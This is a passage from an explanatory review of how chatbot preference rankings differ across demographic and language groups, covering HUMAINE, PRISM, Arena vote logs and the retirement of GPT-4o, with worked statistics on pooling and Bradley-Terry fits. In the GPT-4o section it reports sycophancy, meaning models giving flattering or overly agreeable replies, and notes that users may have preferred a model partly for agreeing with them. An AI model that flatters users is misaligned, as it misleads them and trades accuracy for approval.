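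The panel has 22 strata: six by age, eight by ethnicity and eight by political affiliation, each within one country. A participant picked any topic and typed messages that went to two anonymous models at once. Sending both models the same messages made the comparison fair in one respect, but a follow-up question often suits one model's answer better than the other's. After at least three turns (the median was six), the participant chose the better model or a tie on five questions. Four covered task performance and reasoning; communication style; fluidity of interaction; and trust, ethics and safety. The fifth was about which model was better overall.

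Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6 per cent probability of being the best of the 28 models. But rankings differed between groups, especially between age groups. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 places for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones.

Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain, while Gemini ranked first in both countries. Young and older Americans therefore ranked the two models in opposite order, which would be a crossover interaction if the score differences are larger than chance would produce.

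Even so, most buyers would choose Gemini whether or not they considered age. Only a company with mostly young customers might have reason to choose Magistral.

The tie option helps to tell indifferent voters from divided ones. Only about 10 per cent of votes on the overall winner were ties, so when two models came out nearly level, it was mostly because some people preferred one and some the other. These splits may not reflect lasting differences in taste. The 119,890 judgements work out at just over five per person, so most people compared one pair of models once and might have voted differently after another conversation.

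Ties became more common with age, rising from 9.7 per cent among people under 35 to 12.5 per cent among those aged 55 and over. For task performance, they rose from 32 to 39 per cent. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older users find it harder to tell models apart on task performance, although they may simply be more willing to call a tie. On trust, ethics and safety, 65 per cent of votes were ties, so Magistral's twelfth place on that question may be based on fairly few decisive votes.

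Participants chose their own topics, so some of the age differences could reflect differences in what people ask about. An AI judge classed 71.5 per cent of the conversations as information seeking and only 2.4 per cent as technical assistance, so a company buying a model for programmers can't learn much from these rankings.

### From votes to a score for each group

With 28 models there are 378 possible pairs, and each stratum has between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. An average pair is therefore compared only five to seven times within a stratum, too few for 22 separate leaderboards. Petrova and colleagues instead use a hierarchical statistical model, which estimates the overall scores and the groups' deviations from them at the same time.

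It starts with a global score $\theta$ for each AI model. It then adds an adjustment $u$ for each of the voter's groups, so a 60-year-old white Democrat has one adjustment for age, one for ethnicity and one for politics. If $\Delta u$ is the sum of the three, the advantage of model A over model B for this voter is:

$$\eta=(\theta_A-\theta_B)+\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\,(\Delta u_A-\Delta u_B)$$

Dividing by $\sqrt3$ keeps the combined effect of three adjustments on the same scale as one. A version of the Bradley-Terry formula that allows for ties turns the advantage into probabilities:

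$$P(A)=\frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu}$$

The larger $\nu$ is, the more often people call a tie. When $\nu$ is 0.22, equal models tie 10 per cent of the time. Suppose A's global score is 0.1 higher than B's, but the adjustment for people over 55 is 0.3 lower for A than for B. A voter with no adjustments has a 49.5 per cent chance of picking A and a 40.5 per cent chance of picking B. For a voter over 55 with only the age adjustment, $\eta$ drops to −0.07, and the chances become 41.7 per cent for A and 48.3 per cent for B. Each AI model's adjustments average zero across the groups on an axis, so they measure only how far a group departs from the rest.

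The analysis estimates these adjustments by partial pooling, which draws each group's result towards the overall result, more strongly when the group has little data. The principle is easiest to see with rating gaps. Let $g$ be the gap observed in a subgroup, $SE$ its standard error, $G$ the overall gap, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true gaps across subgroups. The pooled estimate is:

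$$\hat g=G+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+SE^2}\,(g-G)$$

Suppose that everyone rates both models, that individual gaps have a standard deviation of 1 point, that $\tau$ is 0.3 and that $G$ is zero. Three subgroups of different sizes all show a gap of 0.75:

| People in the subgroup | Standard error | Weight on the subgroup's own data | Pooled gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 26% | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 78% | 0.59 |
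| 400 | 0.05 | 97% | 0.73 |

A gap of 0.75 measured from four people is probably mostly luck, so the estimate shrinks it to about a quarter of its size. The same gap measured from 400 people hardly shrinks.

We can also apply the formula to the 32-person experiment. With $r$ at 0.3, a gap between GPT-4 and Claude had a squared standard error of about 0.29, while the four observed gaps had a variance of 0.384. That leaves a variance of about 0.09 for real differences between personality types, or a $\tau$ of 0.3. The Rationals' estimated gap then shrinks from +0.75 to +0.24 and the Idealists' from −0.75 to −0.12. The two types still prefer different models, but their gaps differ by 0.36 points instead of 1.5. With $r$ at zero, the difference would be about 0.9. Four types are far too few to estimate $\tau$ well, so these numbers are only a guide to how sceptical to be.

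HUMAINE estimates a separate $\tau$ for each axis, starting from the assumption that $\tau$ is small, about 0.08 on average. An adjustment of that size would change a model's chance of beating an equal opponent by about two percentage points. If the votes show larger differences on an axis, the estimate of $\tau$ rises and the groups' results move less towards the overall score.

When a small group really does differ from the rest, partial pooling understates the difference. If four people represent a community that strongly prefers model A, the pooled estimate will make that community look nearly average. This estimate is the best guess when nothing else is known about the group, but only more data can show that the group is an exception.

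The last step weights the groups to match the census. The analysis multiplies each group's adjustment by that group's share of the population and adds the results to the model's global score. Suppose a model's adjustments are +0.3 for young people, zero for the middle-aged and −0.3 for older people. If 30 per cent of the population are young, 30 per cent middle-aged and 40 per cent older, the weighted adjustment is −0.03. For a company whose customers are 60 per cent young, 30 per cent middle-aged and 10 per cent older, it is +0.15. A census-weighted leaderboard reflects the preferences of the general public, so a company would do better to use its own customers' shares.

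Weighting also can't correct for characteristics that the weights leave out. For example, people over 55 who take paid online studies may be more comfortable with computers than others their age, and giving their ratings more weight doesn't remove that difference.

The analysis also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up. Petrova and colleagues checked this using tie rates, and found that combinations of characteristics accounted for 7 to 50 per cent of the variation between groups. Some of this is noise. Black supporters of Reform UK, for example, cast only 26 votes, so their tie rate has a standard error of about six percentage points. More importantly, two groups can call ties equally often and still prefer opposite models, so tie rates can't show whether young conservatives and young liberals favour different ones.

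### How much of the movement in rank is real

Ranks exaggerate small differences between closely matched models. A model's HUMAINE score is its expected total from one comparison with each of the other 27 models, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Suppose ten models in the middle of the table are each 0.2 points from the next. A model that loses one point among older users, a drop of less than four percentage points in its average result, falls four or five places. If the models were two points apart, the same drop wouldn't change its rank.

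Below the top two of the 28 models, the uncertainty intervals overlap closely, and Petrova and colleagues describe many lower-ranked models as statistically indistinguishable. The average shift of 2.8 places includes these models, so much of the shift could come from tiny differences in score.

Some of the movement must also be chance. If the pairings were even, a model would take part in about 130 to 190 comparisons per stratum. Its share of the points would then have a standard error of about four percentage points, or one point out of 27. Partial pooling reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

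Rankings vary much more by age than by ethnicity or politics, and chance is a weaker explanation for this difference because the strata are of similar size on all three axes. Even if all the movement by politics were random, and age had the same amount of random movement, that randomness would explain only about 29 per cent of the variance in the age shifts (1.5 squared over 2.8 squared). The calculation is rough, partly because the larger $\tau$ for age also lets more noise through. A direct test would shuffle the participants' ages at random, rerun the analysis and measure how far the ranks still move.

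### PRISM and Community Alignment

An earlier dataset, PRISM, shows how much rankings can change by chance. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples of 300 each from Britain and the United States that roughly matched the census. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. In each conversation, they wrote an opening message and rated answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model.

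The models' rankings depended on who took part. Compared with their overall ranks, Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model dropped seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model gained seven in Africa. But when Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the preference scores varied so much that no model stood out among the top ten. Only about 900 participants came from outside the two census samples, so the regional groups weren't large either, and a change of seven places in one region could reflect culture, conversation topics or chance.

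Ratings also depended on the topic. The model Zephyr did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those where people could ask anything, and Claude 2 showed the reverse pattern. Older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones, so age groups can appear to prefer different models when they have only discussed different topics.

In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues also picked the model that one sample of people rated highest and measured how well it suited others. Using only men's ratings tended to make the outcome worse for everyone else. Using the ratings of 100 white participants instead of 100 representative ones appeared to improve the average outcome for the whole population, but non-white people did worse. No model suited a majority, and when the most popular model in the American sample appeared alongside three others picked at random, people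 chose it at most 45 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if they had no preference.

A panel can reveal disagreements only about the answers its members see. One grieving person may want a reply that affirms their faith, while another wants a secular one. If both models being compared give secular replies, the ratings won't reveal this difference. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, tested how often this happens. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers chose three of the answers to reflect different values, such as traditional or secular ones, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer.

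In all five countries, people's preferences varied widely around a balanced middle, so nationality was a poor guide to what an individual wanted. The 21 models Zhang and colleagues tested varied much less. Their answers in English leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. A small rating gap between two current models may therefore mean only that the models are similar, and is weak evidence of how much their users have in common.

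Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write several answers that reflected different values, so that comparisons between them would be more informative. Their dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, 66 per cent of them in languages other than English. The median participant made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, whereas in PRISM only one person judged the answers to each prompt. This overlap makes it easier to tell whether two people disagree or were just reacting to different prompts.

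### How much a person's group explains

Panels report averages for groups, but people within a group also differ. The rating gap that person $p$ in group $k$ shows on one occasion $t$ has four parts:

$$g_{pt}=G+\gamma_k+\delta_p+\varepsilon_{pt}$$

$G$ is the overall gap, $\gamma_k$ is the group's deviation from it, $\delta_p$ is the person's lasting deviation from their group, and $\varepsilon_{pt}$ is noise that would change if they tried the models again.

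If two equally large groups have average gaps of +0.2 and −0.2, $G$ is zero. If lasting differences within each group have a standard deviation of 0.6 and noise has one of 0.8, the groups account for 4 per cent of the variance, lasting differences between individuals for 35 per cent, and noise for 62 per cent. With 400 people in each group, the difference between the groups would be almost six standard errors, which is overwhelming evidence that it exists. Yet 37 per cent of the first group, which prefers model A on average, would have a lasting preference for model B.

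The ecological fallacy is inferring what a person prefers from the average of their group. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) examined how much group membership helps to predict individual ratings, using 111,780 ratings of how toxic online comments were, from 5,002 people. Their baseline program learned each person's rating habits separately. They then added components shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people at random to groups of the same sizes. The real groups predicted ratings no better than the random ones, and neither significantly improved on the baseline.

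That test was demanding, because the program already had each person's earlier ratings. A company usually has to choose for new customers knowing only a few basic facts about them. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this case with 147,297 ratings of texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. The researchers trained a Llama model to predict how a given person would rate a given text. For people in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education improved the predictions a little, and adding an identification number for each person improved them much more. For new people, the demographic facts gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The small improvement for people in the training data came mainly from those with a rare combination of characteristics, which identified them almost as well as a number.

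Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, used a more traditional statistical analysis to look for group differences in four datasets of ratings for hate speech and offensive language. They allowed for the fact that some people are stricter than others. In the two datasets that they analysed whole, no characteristic of the raters had a clear effect on its own. Some effects appeared only for particular texts or combinations of groups. For example, hateful words affected older people's ratings more, and the effect of age reversed between liberals and conservatives. When they divided the raters of a third dataset into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

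*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that ethnicity and gender are consistently linked to polarised ratings of toxic language, although the effects are small. But people may disagree more by ethnicity about an insult aimed at their own group than about help with an email, so studies of toxicity could just as easily overstate as understate how much groups differ over how helpful AI models are.

In surveys of Americans, political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks, according to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026). When language models simulated the respondents, the figures were 60 to 69 per cent for gender roles and up to 67 per cent for banks. Evaluators who use simulated users to look for group differences are therefore likely to greatly overestimate them.

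Individual differences are hard to separate from noise because the same person has to judge the same models repeatedly. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated emojis that language models had produced for a set of sentences. Of the variance due to raters, sentences and noise, 29 per cent came from differences in how generously the three rated and 23 per cent from disagreements about particular sentences. Differences between the models accounted for 0.7 per cent of the total variation. Leaving out one rater could move Claude 3 Haiku from third place to first or last. Three people can't represent any group, but the study shows how easily the choice of raters can decide a ranking when models are close.

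Individual people's ratings can also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person scored identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, and sometimes as many as 90. The search looked only for inconsistent pairs, so it doesn't show how common they are. A follow-up to PRISM, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), offers a better measure. About two years after the original study, 530 of its participants returned to talk with four models, then both rated and ranked them. The two methods agreed on a person's favourite in only 68.8 per cent of trials, even though both were based on the same conversations.

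The follow-up also tested whether personalising a model to someone's tastes improves it for them. One model had learned from the pooled PRISM ratings of all participants, and another had also learned from each person's own ratings. On a 100-point scale, people scored the personalised model only 1.5 points above the pooled model, which scored 4.3 points above an ordinary Llama model. Most of the improvement therefore came from preferences that people shared, though a method that learned more from each person's limited data might have found larger individual differences.

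Models told the user's demographic characteristics received the lowest average rating, 52, compared with 59 for a model given a written summary of their preferences and 65 for the personalised model. Models given either kind of description wrote shorter answers, which explains much of their lower ratings.

These results are consistent with HUMAINE's large shifts in rank. If a model's chance of winning falls from 52 per cent among younger users to 48 per cent among older users, it can drop several places when many models have similar scores. But using age to guess how a particular person would vote would be right only about 52 per cent of the time.

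## What votes and usage on deployed systems show

Public leaderboards and chatbot services record the choices of far more people than any panel does, and these people use the models for their own purposes. But the records contain almost nothing about who made each choice, so although it is easy to suspect that users have opposite preferences, it is hard to demonstrate this.

### What a vote log records

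Arena publishes samples of its votes for researchers. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. Each record includes the prompt, its language, the kind of task, the time, the names of the two models and the outcome. The records don't show whether 50 votes came from 50 people or from one, and they don't include voters' ages or personalities. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the language of the prompt is the only clue to which group a voter belongs to.

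About 30 per cent of the prompts concern programming and AI, which suggests that developers are heavily overrepresented among the voters. More than 1,000 prompts are just a greeting such as "hi there". The two answers to a greeting often barely differ, but people still picked a winner in 79 per cent of these cases, compared with 72.5 per cent of all votes. Jung and colleagues regard many of these choices as arbitrary. If they are, they split roughly evenly between the models and look just like a disagreement between two groups of users.

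Labelling each vote by voter, even anonymously, would make opposite preferences much easier to detect. Suppose half the voters choose model A over model B 80 per cent of the time, and the other half do so 20 per cent of the time. Without labels, their votes look the same as those of a population that chooses at random, because both split evenly between the models. With labels, we could compare two votes by the same person on this pair, which would agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) in the divided population and 50 per cent in the random one.

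### Why a Bradley-Terry fit gives the two models equal scores

With 500 votes from each of these groups, the counts are:

| Voters | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 400 | 100 | +241 |
| Second group | 100 | 400 | −241 |
| Both groups | 500 | 500 | 0 |

With two models, Bradley-Terry scores depend only on each model's total votes. The totals are equal here, so the scores are too. But each group on its own has a strong preference, equivalent to a 241-point lead. On a real leaderboard, a lead that size would separate the best models from mediocre ones.

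Disagreement between groups also narrows the gaps on a leaderboard when it doesn't cancel them completely. If one group prefers model A to model B by 95 to 5 and an equally large group is split 50 to 50, A's lead is 512 points in the first group and zero in the second, an average of 256. But A wins 72.5 per cent of the combined votes, a lead of only 168 points. Close scores on a leaderboard may therefore reflect conflicting preferences, or may just mean that the models are about equally good.

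### The Borda count

With three or more models, the Bradley-Terry fit has to reconcile all the pairs at once, and it's less obvious what it does when voters disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that it ranks the options in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. Under that rule, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. Dividing the points by the number of voters and rivals gives the candidate's average win rate. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of all voters who prefer $a$ to $b$, and there are $m$ models, the paper's version is:

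$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{b}p(a,b)$$

(The sum includes the model itself, which counts as half a win for every model and so doesn't affect the order.)

The reason is fairly simple. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are those for which every model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If all pairs are equally common, this means that for each model $a$:

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\xi_b-\xi_a}}=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

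The left side is larger for models with higher scores. The right side is the model's total win rate, so a model with a higher average win rate must also have a higher score.

The Borda count can put a different model first than a majority would. Say that 60 per cent of users prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 40 per cent prefer B to C and C to A:

| Model | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
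|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

A beats both rivals, but B has the highest average and comes first. The resulting scores put B 53 Elo points ahead of A, which implies that A would win 42 per cent of the votes between them, but it actually wins 60 per cent. If C were removed from the leaderboard, A would move 70 points ahead of B without anyone changing their mind about either. Khalaf and colleagues object to Bradley-Terry rankings partly for this reason and partly because adding near-copies of a model can reorder the others.

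B is a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last. A company that can offer only one model might well prefer a compromise to a model that 40 per cent of its users like least. But the score alone doesn't show that B is a compromise.

The theorem assumes unlimited votes and pairs drawn uniformly at random. Arena shows closely ranked models together more often, but its reweighting of the votes should bring its rankings close to the Borda order. The theorem also covers only the order of the scores, not the distances between them.

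Siththaranjan and colleagues focus on chatbot training, where developers fit the same formula to people's choices between answers. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the data, such as who made it. In their example, a college admissions chatbot learns from its customers whether to mention the Pell Grant, an American programme for low-income students. Most customers are from richer families and would rather read about something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which helps the majority slightly but hurts the minority badly. Averaging accurate ratings of usefulness could lead to the opposite decision, because the grant matters much more to poorer students.

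### Do votes that cancel reveal conflicting groups?

Moondra and colleagues looked for hidden groups in the Arena sample that Jung and colleagues describe. They used 89,193 votes with a winner and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages, and found that most of the votes with a winner cancel out. A vote for A over B is cancelled if it can be paired with a vote for B over A. The abstract gives the cancelled share as "nearly two-thirds", but the introduction gives 72.28 per cent. The researchers argue that this apparent noise is a mixture of groups whose members agree with each other but conflict with other groups.

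Cancellation can't show this. If 64 of 100 voters choose A and 36 choose B, the 36 votes for B cancel 36 of the votes for A, so 72 per cent of the votes cancel. In general, if a share $p$ of the votes goes to the more popular model, the cancelled share is:

$$2\,(1-p)$$

Many different populations could produce a $p$ of 0.64. Every voter might mildly favour A and pick it with probability 0.64, depending on the question and on luck. Or 64 per cent of voters might always pick A while the rest always pick B. Or half the voters might pick A 94 per cent of the time and the other half 34 per cent of the time. All three populations give 72 per cent cancellation, because the calculation uses only the total votes for each model.

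The 72 per cent is lower than chance would produce. The 52 models form 1,326 pairs, so there are about 67 votes per pair. If the votes were evenly spread and voters chose at random, about 90 per cent would cancel. Voters as a whole therefore favour some models over others.

The paper also reports that the global ranking, fitted to all the votes, predicts the winner with at least 70 per cent probability for only about a tenth of votes. That isn't evidence of groups either. A probability of 70 per cent requires a lead of 147 Elo points, and the first and fifteenth models in the paper's ranking are only 108 points apart. If two models are nearly equal, each has close to a 50 per cent chance of winning a vote, even when all voters have the same tastes.

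The paper also claims that the top 50 models are practically indistinguishable, with the first having at most a 53 per cent chance of beating the fiftieth. But its own table has Gemini 2.5 Pro in first place with 1,144 points and GPT-4o mini in fiftieth with 876. On the usual Elo scale, a 268-point gap means the higher model wins 82 per cent of the time. The 53 per cent comes from a 50-point gap on Arena's website in May 2026, which the paper converts to a probability with a formula based on $e$ instead of 10. The usual formula gives 57 per cent for that gap. The models in this sample therefore differed more than the abstract suggests, so there is less similarity between them for conflicting groups of users to explain.

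### Rankings for separate languages

The stronger argument for hidden groups comes from dividing the votes. Moondra and colleagues fitted nearly 400 separate rankings, one for every group with at least 50 votes, defining groups by language, language family, task, or a combination of language and task. The single-task rankings looked much like the global ranking, but the language rankings had far larger gaps between models and gave much higher probabilities to the winners that voters had actually chosen. According to the abstract, the spread of Elo scores increased by two orders of magnitude.

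Such an increase is too large to reflect anyone's preferences. The global scores run from 867 to 1,144, a spread of 277 points. A spread a hundred times as wide would be 27,700 points, which would put the odds of the top model beating the bottom one at about $10^{69}$ to one, and no group of people agrees that strongly about chatbots.

Overfitting is a more likely cause. With 50 votes and 52 models, each model takes part in about two votes. Even if voters chose at random, about 12 models would have only wins and about 12 only losses. A model that has never lost has no best-fitting score, because raising its score always makes the recorded votes more probable. The software stops at some very large number, and the ranking then "predicts" those same votes with near certainty. The paper's formula does nothing to limit such scores, whereas partial pooling would.

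In small groups, voters also never compare most models with each other. On Italian creative-writing prompts, voters preferred a version of Llama 4 to GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 to an experimental Amazon model, but nobody compared a model from one pair with a model from the other. The fit still ranked all four, with Llama first and o3 second. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in a footnote.

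One check that could separate overfitting from real differences between languages is to compare the languages with random groups of votes, which should have no preferences of their own. The paper does this, and the random groups' rankings have much smaller spreads. However, it doesn't give the size of the random groups, which matters because smaller groups would be expected to have more extreme scores even if language made no difference. If the votes were spread evenly over 116 languages, each would have about 770, and most have fewer than that if a handful of languages dominate. The ten kinds of task would have at least 8,900 each on average. A fair comparison would pair each language with a random group that has the same number of votes.

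The other check is to predict votes that were not used in the fitting, which Moondra and colleagues did not do. They tested the global ranking on the votes it was fitted to, and each language's ranking on that language's own votes. This strongly favours the language rankings, because a ranking with 52 adjustable scores can match 50 votes very closely but has little room to adjust to 89,000. The paper's method of selecting several models to serve different users relies on the same rankings, so it has the same problem.

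Among languages with at least 100 votes, the global ranking fitted those with many votes no better than those with few, according to the paper's appendix. This is some evidence against the idea that the largest languages shaped the ranking while smaller ones had opposite preferences, because the ranking should then have fitted the largest languages better.

Khalaf and colleagues did set aside 20 per cent of the votes for testing. They divided Arena's voters into four language groups and used the other 80 per cent of the votes to choose a mixture of models. When they based the choice on all languages' votes together, the result was Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Mixtures that took account of the worst-served language did better for that language on the unseen votes than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. This suggests that at least some of the differences between languages are real, though part of the improvement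 may come from spreading the choice over several models, which makes any choice less sensitive to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's win rates were about six percentage points lower on the unseen votes than on the votes used to choose it, so overfitting matters even without dividing the voters into nearly 400 groups.

For some pairs of models, the majority of votes favours one model in some languages and the other model in others. In the five most disputed pairs, two votes drawn from different language groups had a 42 to 47 per cent chance of coming from groups with opposite majorities. Non-English users, for example, tended to prefer Gemini 2.0 Flash to a version of Claude Opus 4 that ranked higher overall. These reversals would be crossover interactions, but some are probably luck, because the five pairs are the most extreme of a large number and a handful of votes can decide the majority in a small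 language group.

### Different tastes or different quality

Even a reversal that holds up on new votes might not reflect a difference in taste. The language of a prompt is evidence about the user, but it also changes the model's task. If model A writes clumsy Polish and good English, Polish speakers will prefer model B and English speakers may prefer A, although all of them want the same thing from a chatbot. Someone who speaks both languages would agree with each group about the answers in its language.

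This could explain the most dramatic example in the analysis by Moondra and colleagues. Grok 4 ranked third overall but last of 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic language family, which includes Arabic, Hausa and Somali. People who write in these languages may dislike something about Grok's style, but Grok may instead be weak in some of the languages, or the ranking may rest on very few votes. Language groups may also ask about different things, as age groups did in PRISM.

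The best test would be for bilingual people to compare the same two models on equivalent tasks in both languages. If a person's preference changes with the language of the prompt, the cause is the quality of the answers in each language. If Polish speakers still prefer B when they work in English, and native English speakers with the same tasks prefer A, the difference comes from the users.

Whether the gap comes from poor Polish or from different tastes hardly matters to a company with Polish customers, because it should look at results for Polish either way. It matters a lot for the question of whether averages hide differences in what people find helpful. Training the model on more Polish text would close a gap caused by poor Polish, but a difference in taste would remain even between two models with flawless Polish. The vote log can't separate the two explanations, and it provides no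 evidence on personality.

### The replacement of GPT-4o

Companies that run chatbots can also see which models people choose to use. They rarely publish this data, but OpenAI released a few figures and explanations after it replaced GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users had talked to every day.

GPT-5 took over from GPT-4o and several other models as ChatGPT's default on 7 August 2025, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). The announcement called the new model smarter, more accurate and "less effusively agreeable". Many users protested, and some described losing a friend. A day later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let subscribers to the Plus plan keep using GPT-4o, in a post that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduces on a blog. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record its return to the menu for all paying users on 12 August. Three days after that, OpenAI made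 GPT-5 warmer because people had found it too reserved. (*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes GPT-4o as restored to its place as the default for paying users, but the release notes mention only an option in the menu.)

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. It removed the model on 13 February. Business and education customers could use it in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

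A group this small can't affect an average rating. Suppose 0.1 per cent of users give GPT-4o a 5 and its successor a 1, the largest gap the scale allows, and everyone else rates the two equally. The overall gap is then:

$$G=0.001\times 4=0.004$$

No evaluation would detect a difference of 0.004 points, and a vote count would shift by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. But OpenAI reported more than 700 million weekly users in September 2025, and 0.1 per cent of 700 million is 700,000 people. The number who chose GPT-4o on a given day was probably lower, because fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day than in a week.

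The 0.1 per cent also doesn't measure how many people preferred GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't say whether the figure covers all users or only those who could choose. Since August, only paying users had been able to use GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a menu. If, for illustration, 5 per cent of users paid and the figure covers everyone, then 2 per cent of those with a choice used GPT-4o on a typical day. Some people who preferred it may have kept the default out of habit or moved to another company's chatbot. Others may have been content with the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, whose personality OpenAI had adjusted in response to the complaints.

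Protest posts have the opposite bias, because people with no complaint don't write them. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. They came from 381 accounts, an average of nearly four posts each. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and some did both. These are percentages of posts by people who had joined a campaign, so they can't be used to estimate how common attachment or dependence was among ChatGPT's users.

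The posts also mix opinions about the models with anger at OpenAI, and someone can resent the removal of a model without finding it more helpful than the new one. Many users objected to losing the choice of model, and one wrote, "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel." *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), covering a much larger set of posts, found the same mixture. Its largest group of themes, with 17,335 posts or 30 per cent of those it could classify, combines users' experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in the company.

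First impressions of GPT-5 were unreliable too. The system that chose which version of GPT-5 should answer a question broke on launch day. In a post that Willison reproduces, Altman admitted that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some of the early complaints were therefore about a fault that OpenAI soon fixed.

We can't determine any subgroup's rating gap from this episode, because comparable groups of people didn't rate both models on the same tasks. Nobody surveyed the protesters or the users who were happy with GPT-5, so we don't know whether the protesters were Idealists, lonely, or unusually creative. By March 2026, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* had found no published study that measured whether the newer models were as cold as the protesters described.

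Attachment is also different from helpfulness. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 gave flattering or overly agreeable replies to less than 6 per cent of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5 per cent, and acknowledges that reducing such replies can make users less satisfied. Participants in the debate experiment were also more satisfied with a chatbot that shared their opinions. Some users may have missed GPT-4o because it helped them more, and others because it agreed with them more. Both groups might rate GPT-4o higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

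## Choosing models when groups of users disagree

How a company should respond to a real difference between groups depends on whether it wants to give everyone the same model, let users choose from a menu, or assign each user a model based on their group. The average rating is the right criterion when everyone gets the same model, but it can be badly misleading for the other two options.

### When the average is the right criterion

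If everyone gets the same model, the one with the highest average rating gives users the most help in total. This remains true when groups disagree, because the average weighs each group's preference by its size and strength. This assumes that one person's 4 means about the same as another's, and that the raters resemble the people who will use the model. A company that chooses this model has to accept that gains for some users make up for losses for others, which is a value judgement. A hospital might prefer a model that every group of staff finds acceptable, even if another model has a slightly higher average.

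For a menu, a model's average matters much less than whether it is somebody's favourite. In this invented example, three groups rate four models:

| Model | Programmers (40%) | Writers (35%) | Students (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.63 |
| B | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.53 |
| C | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.33 |
| D | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.20 |

A is the best single model, although no group likes it best. If the company can offer two models and users pick the one that suits them, the value of a menu $S$ is the average of each group's highest rating within it, where $r_{km}$ is group $k$'s rating of model $m$:

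$$V(S)=\sum_k w_k\,\max_{m\in S} r_{km}$$

If each group uses whichever it prefers of A and B, the two models with the highest averages, the average rating is 3.98. Offering C and D instead, the two with the lowest averages, raises it to 4.53, because D suits the programmers and C suits everyone else. Giving each group its favourite of all four models would raise the average to 4.70.

A menu of models gives its full benefit only if users find the model that suits them, and many will never look beyond the default. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) proposes a program that helps a user search a large menu. The user picks the better of two models' answers to the same prompt, and the program updates its estimate of how much the user would like each model, including untried models similar to those two. It then chooses the next pair from models that look promising or whose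 estimates are still uncertain, and repeats this until the user's budget of money or rounds runs out. The program therefore doesn't have to guess the user's preferences from their group.

### What assignment by personality would gain

The 32-person experiment by Yunusov and colleagues can serve as a test case for assignment by group. With equal numbers of each Keirsey type, GPT-4 is the better single model, with an average of 3.86. Giving each type the model it rated higher results in:

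$$\frac{4.3125+4.3750+3.8125+3.6875}{4}=4.05$$

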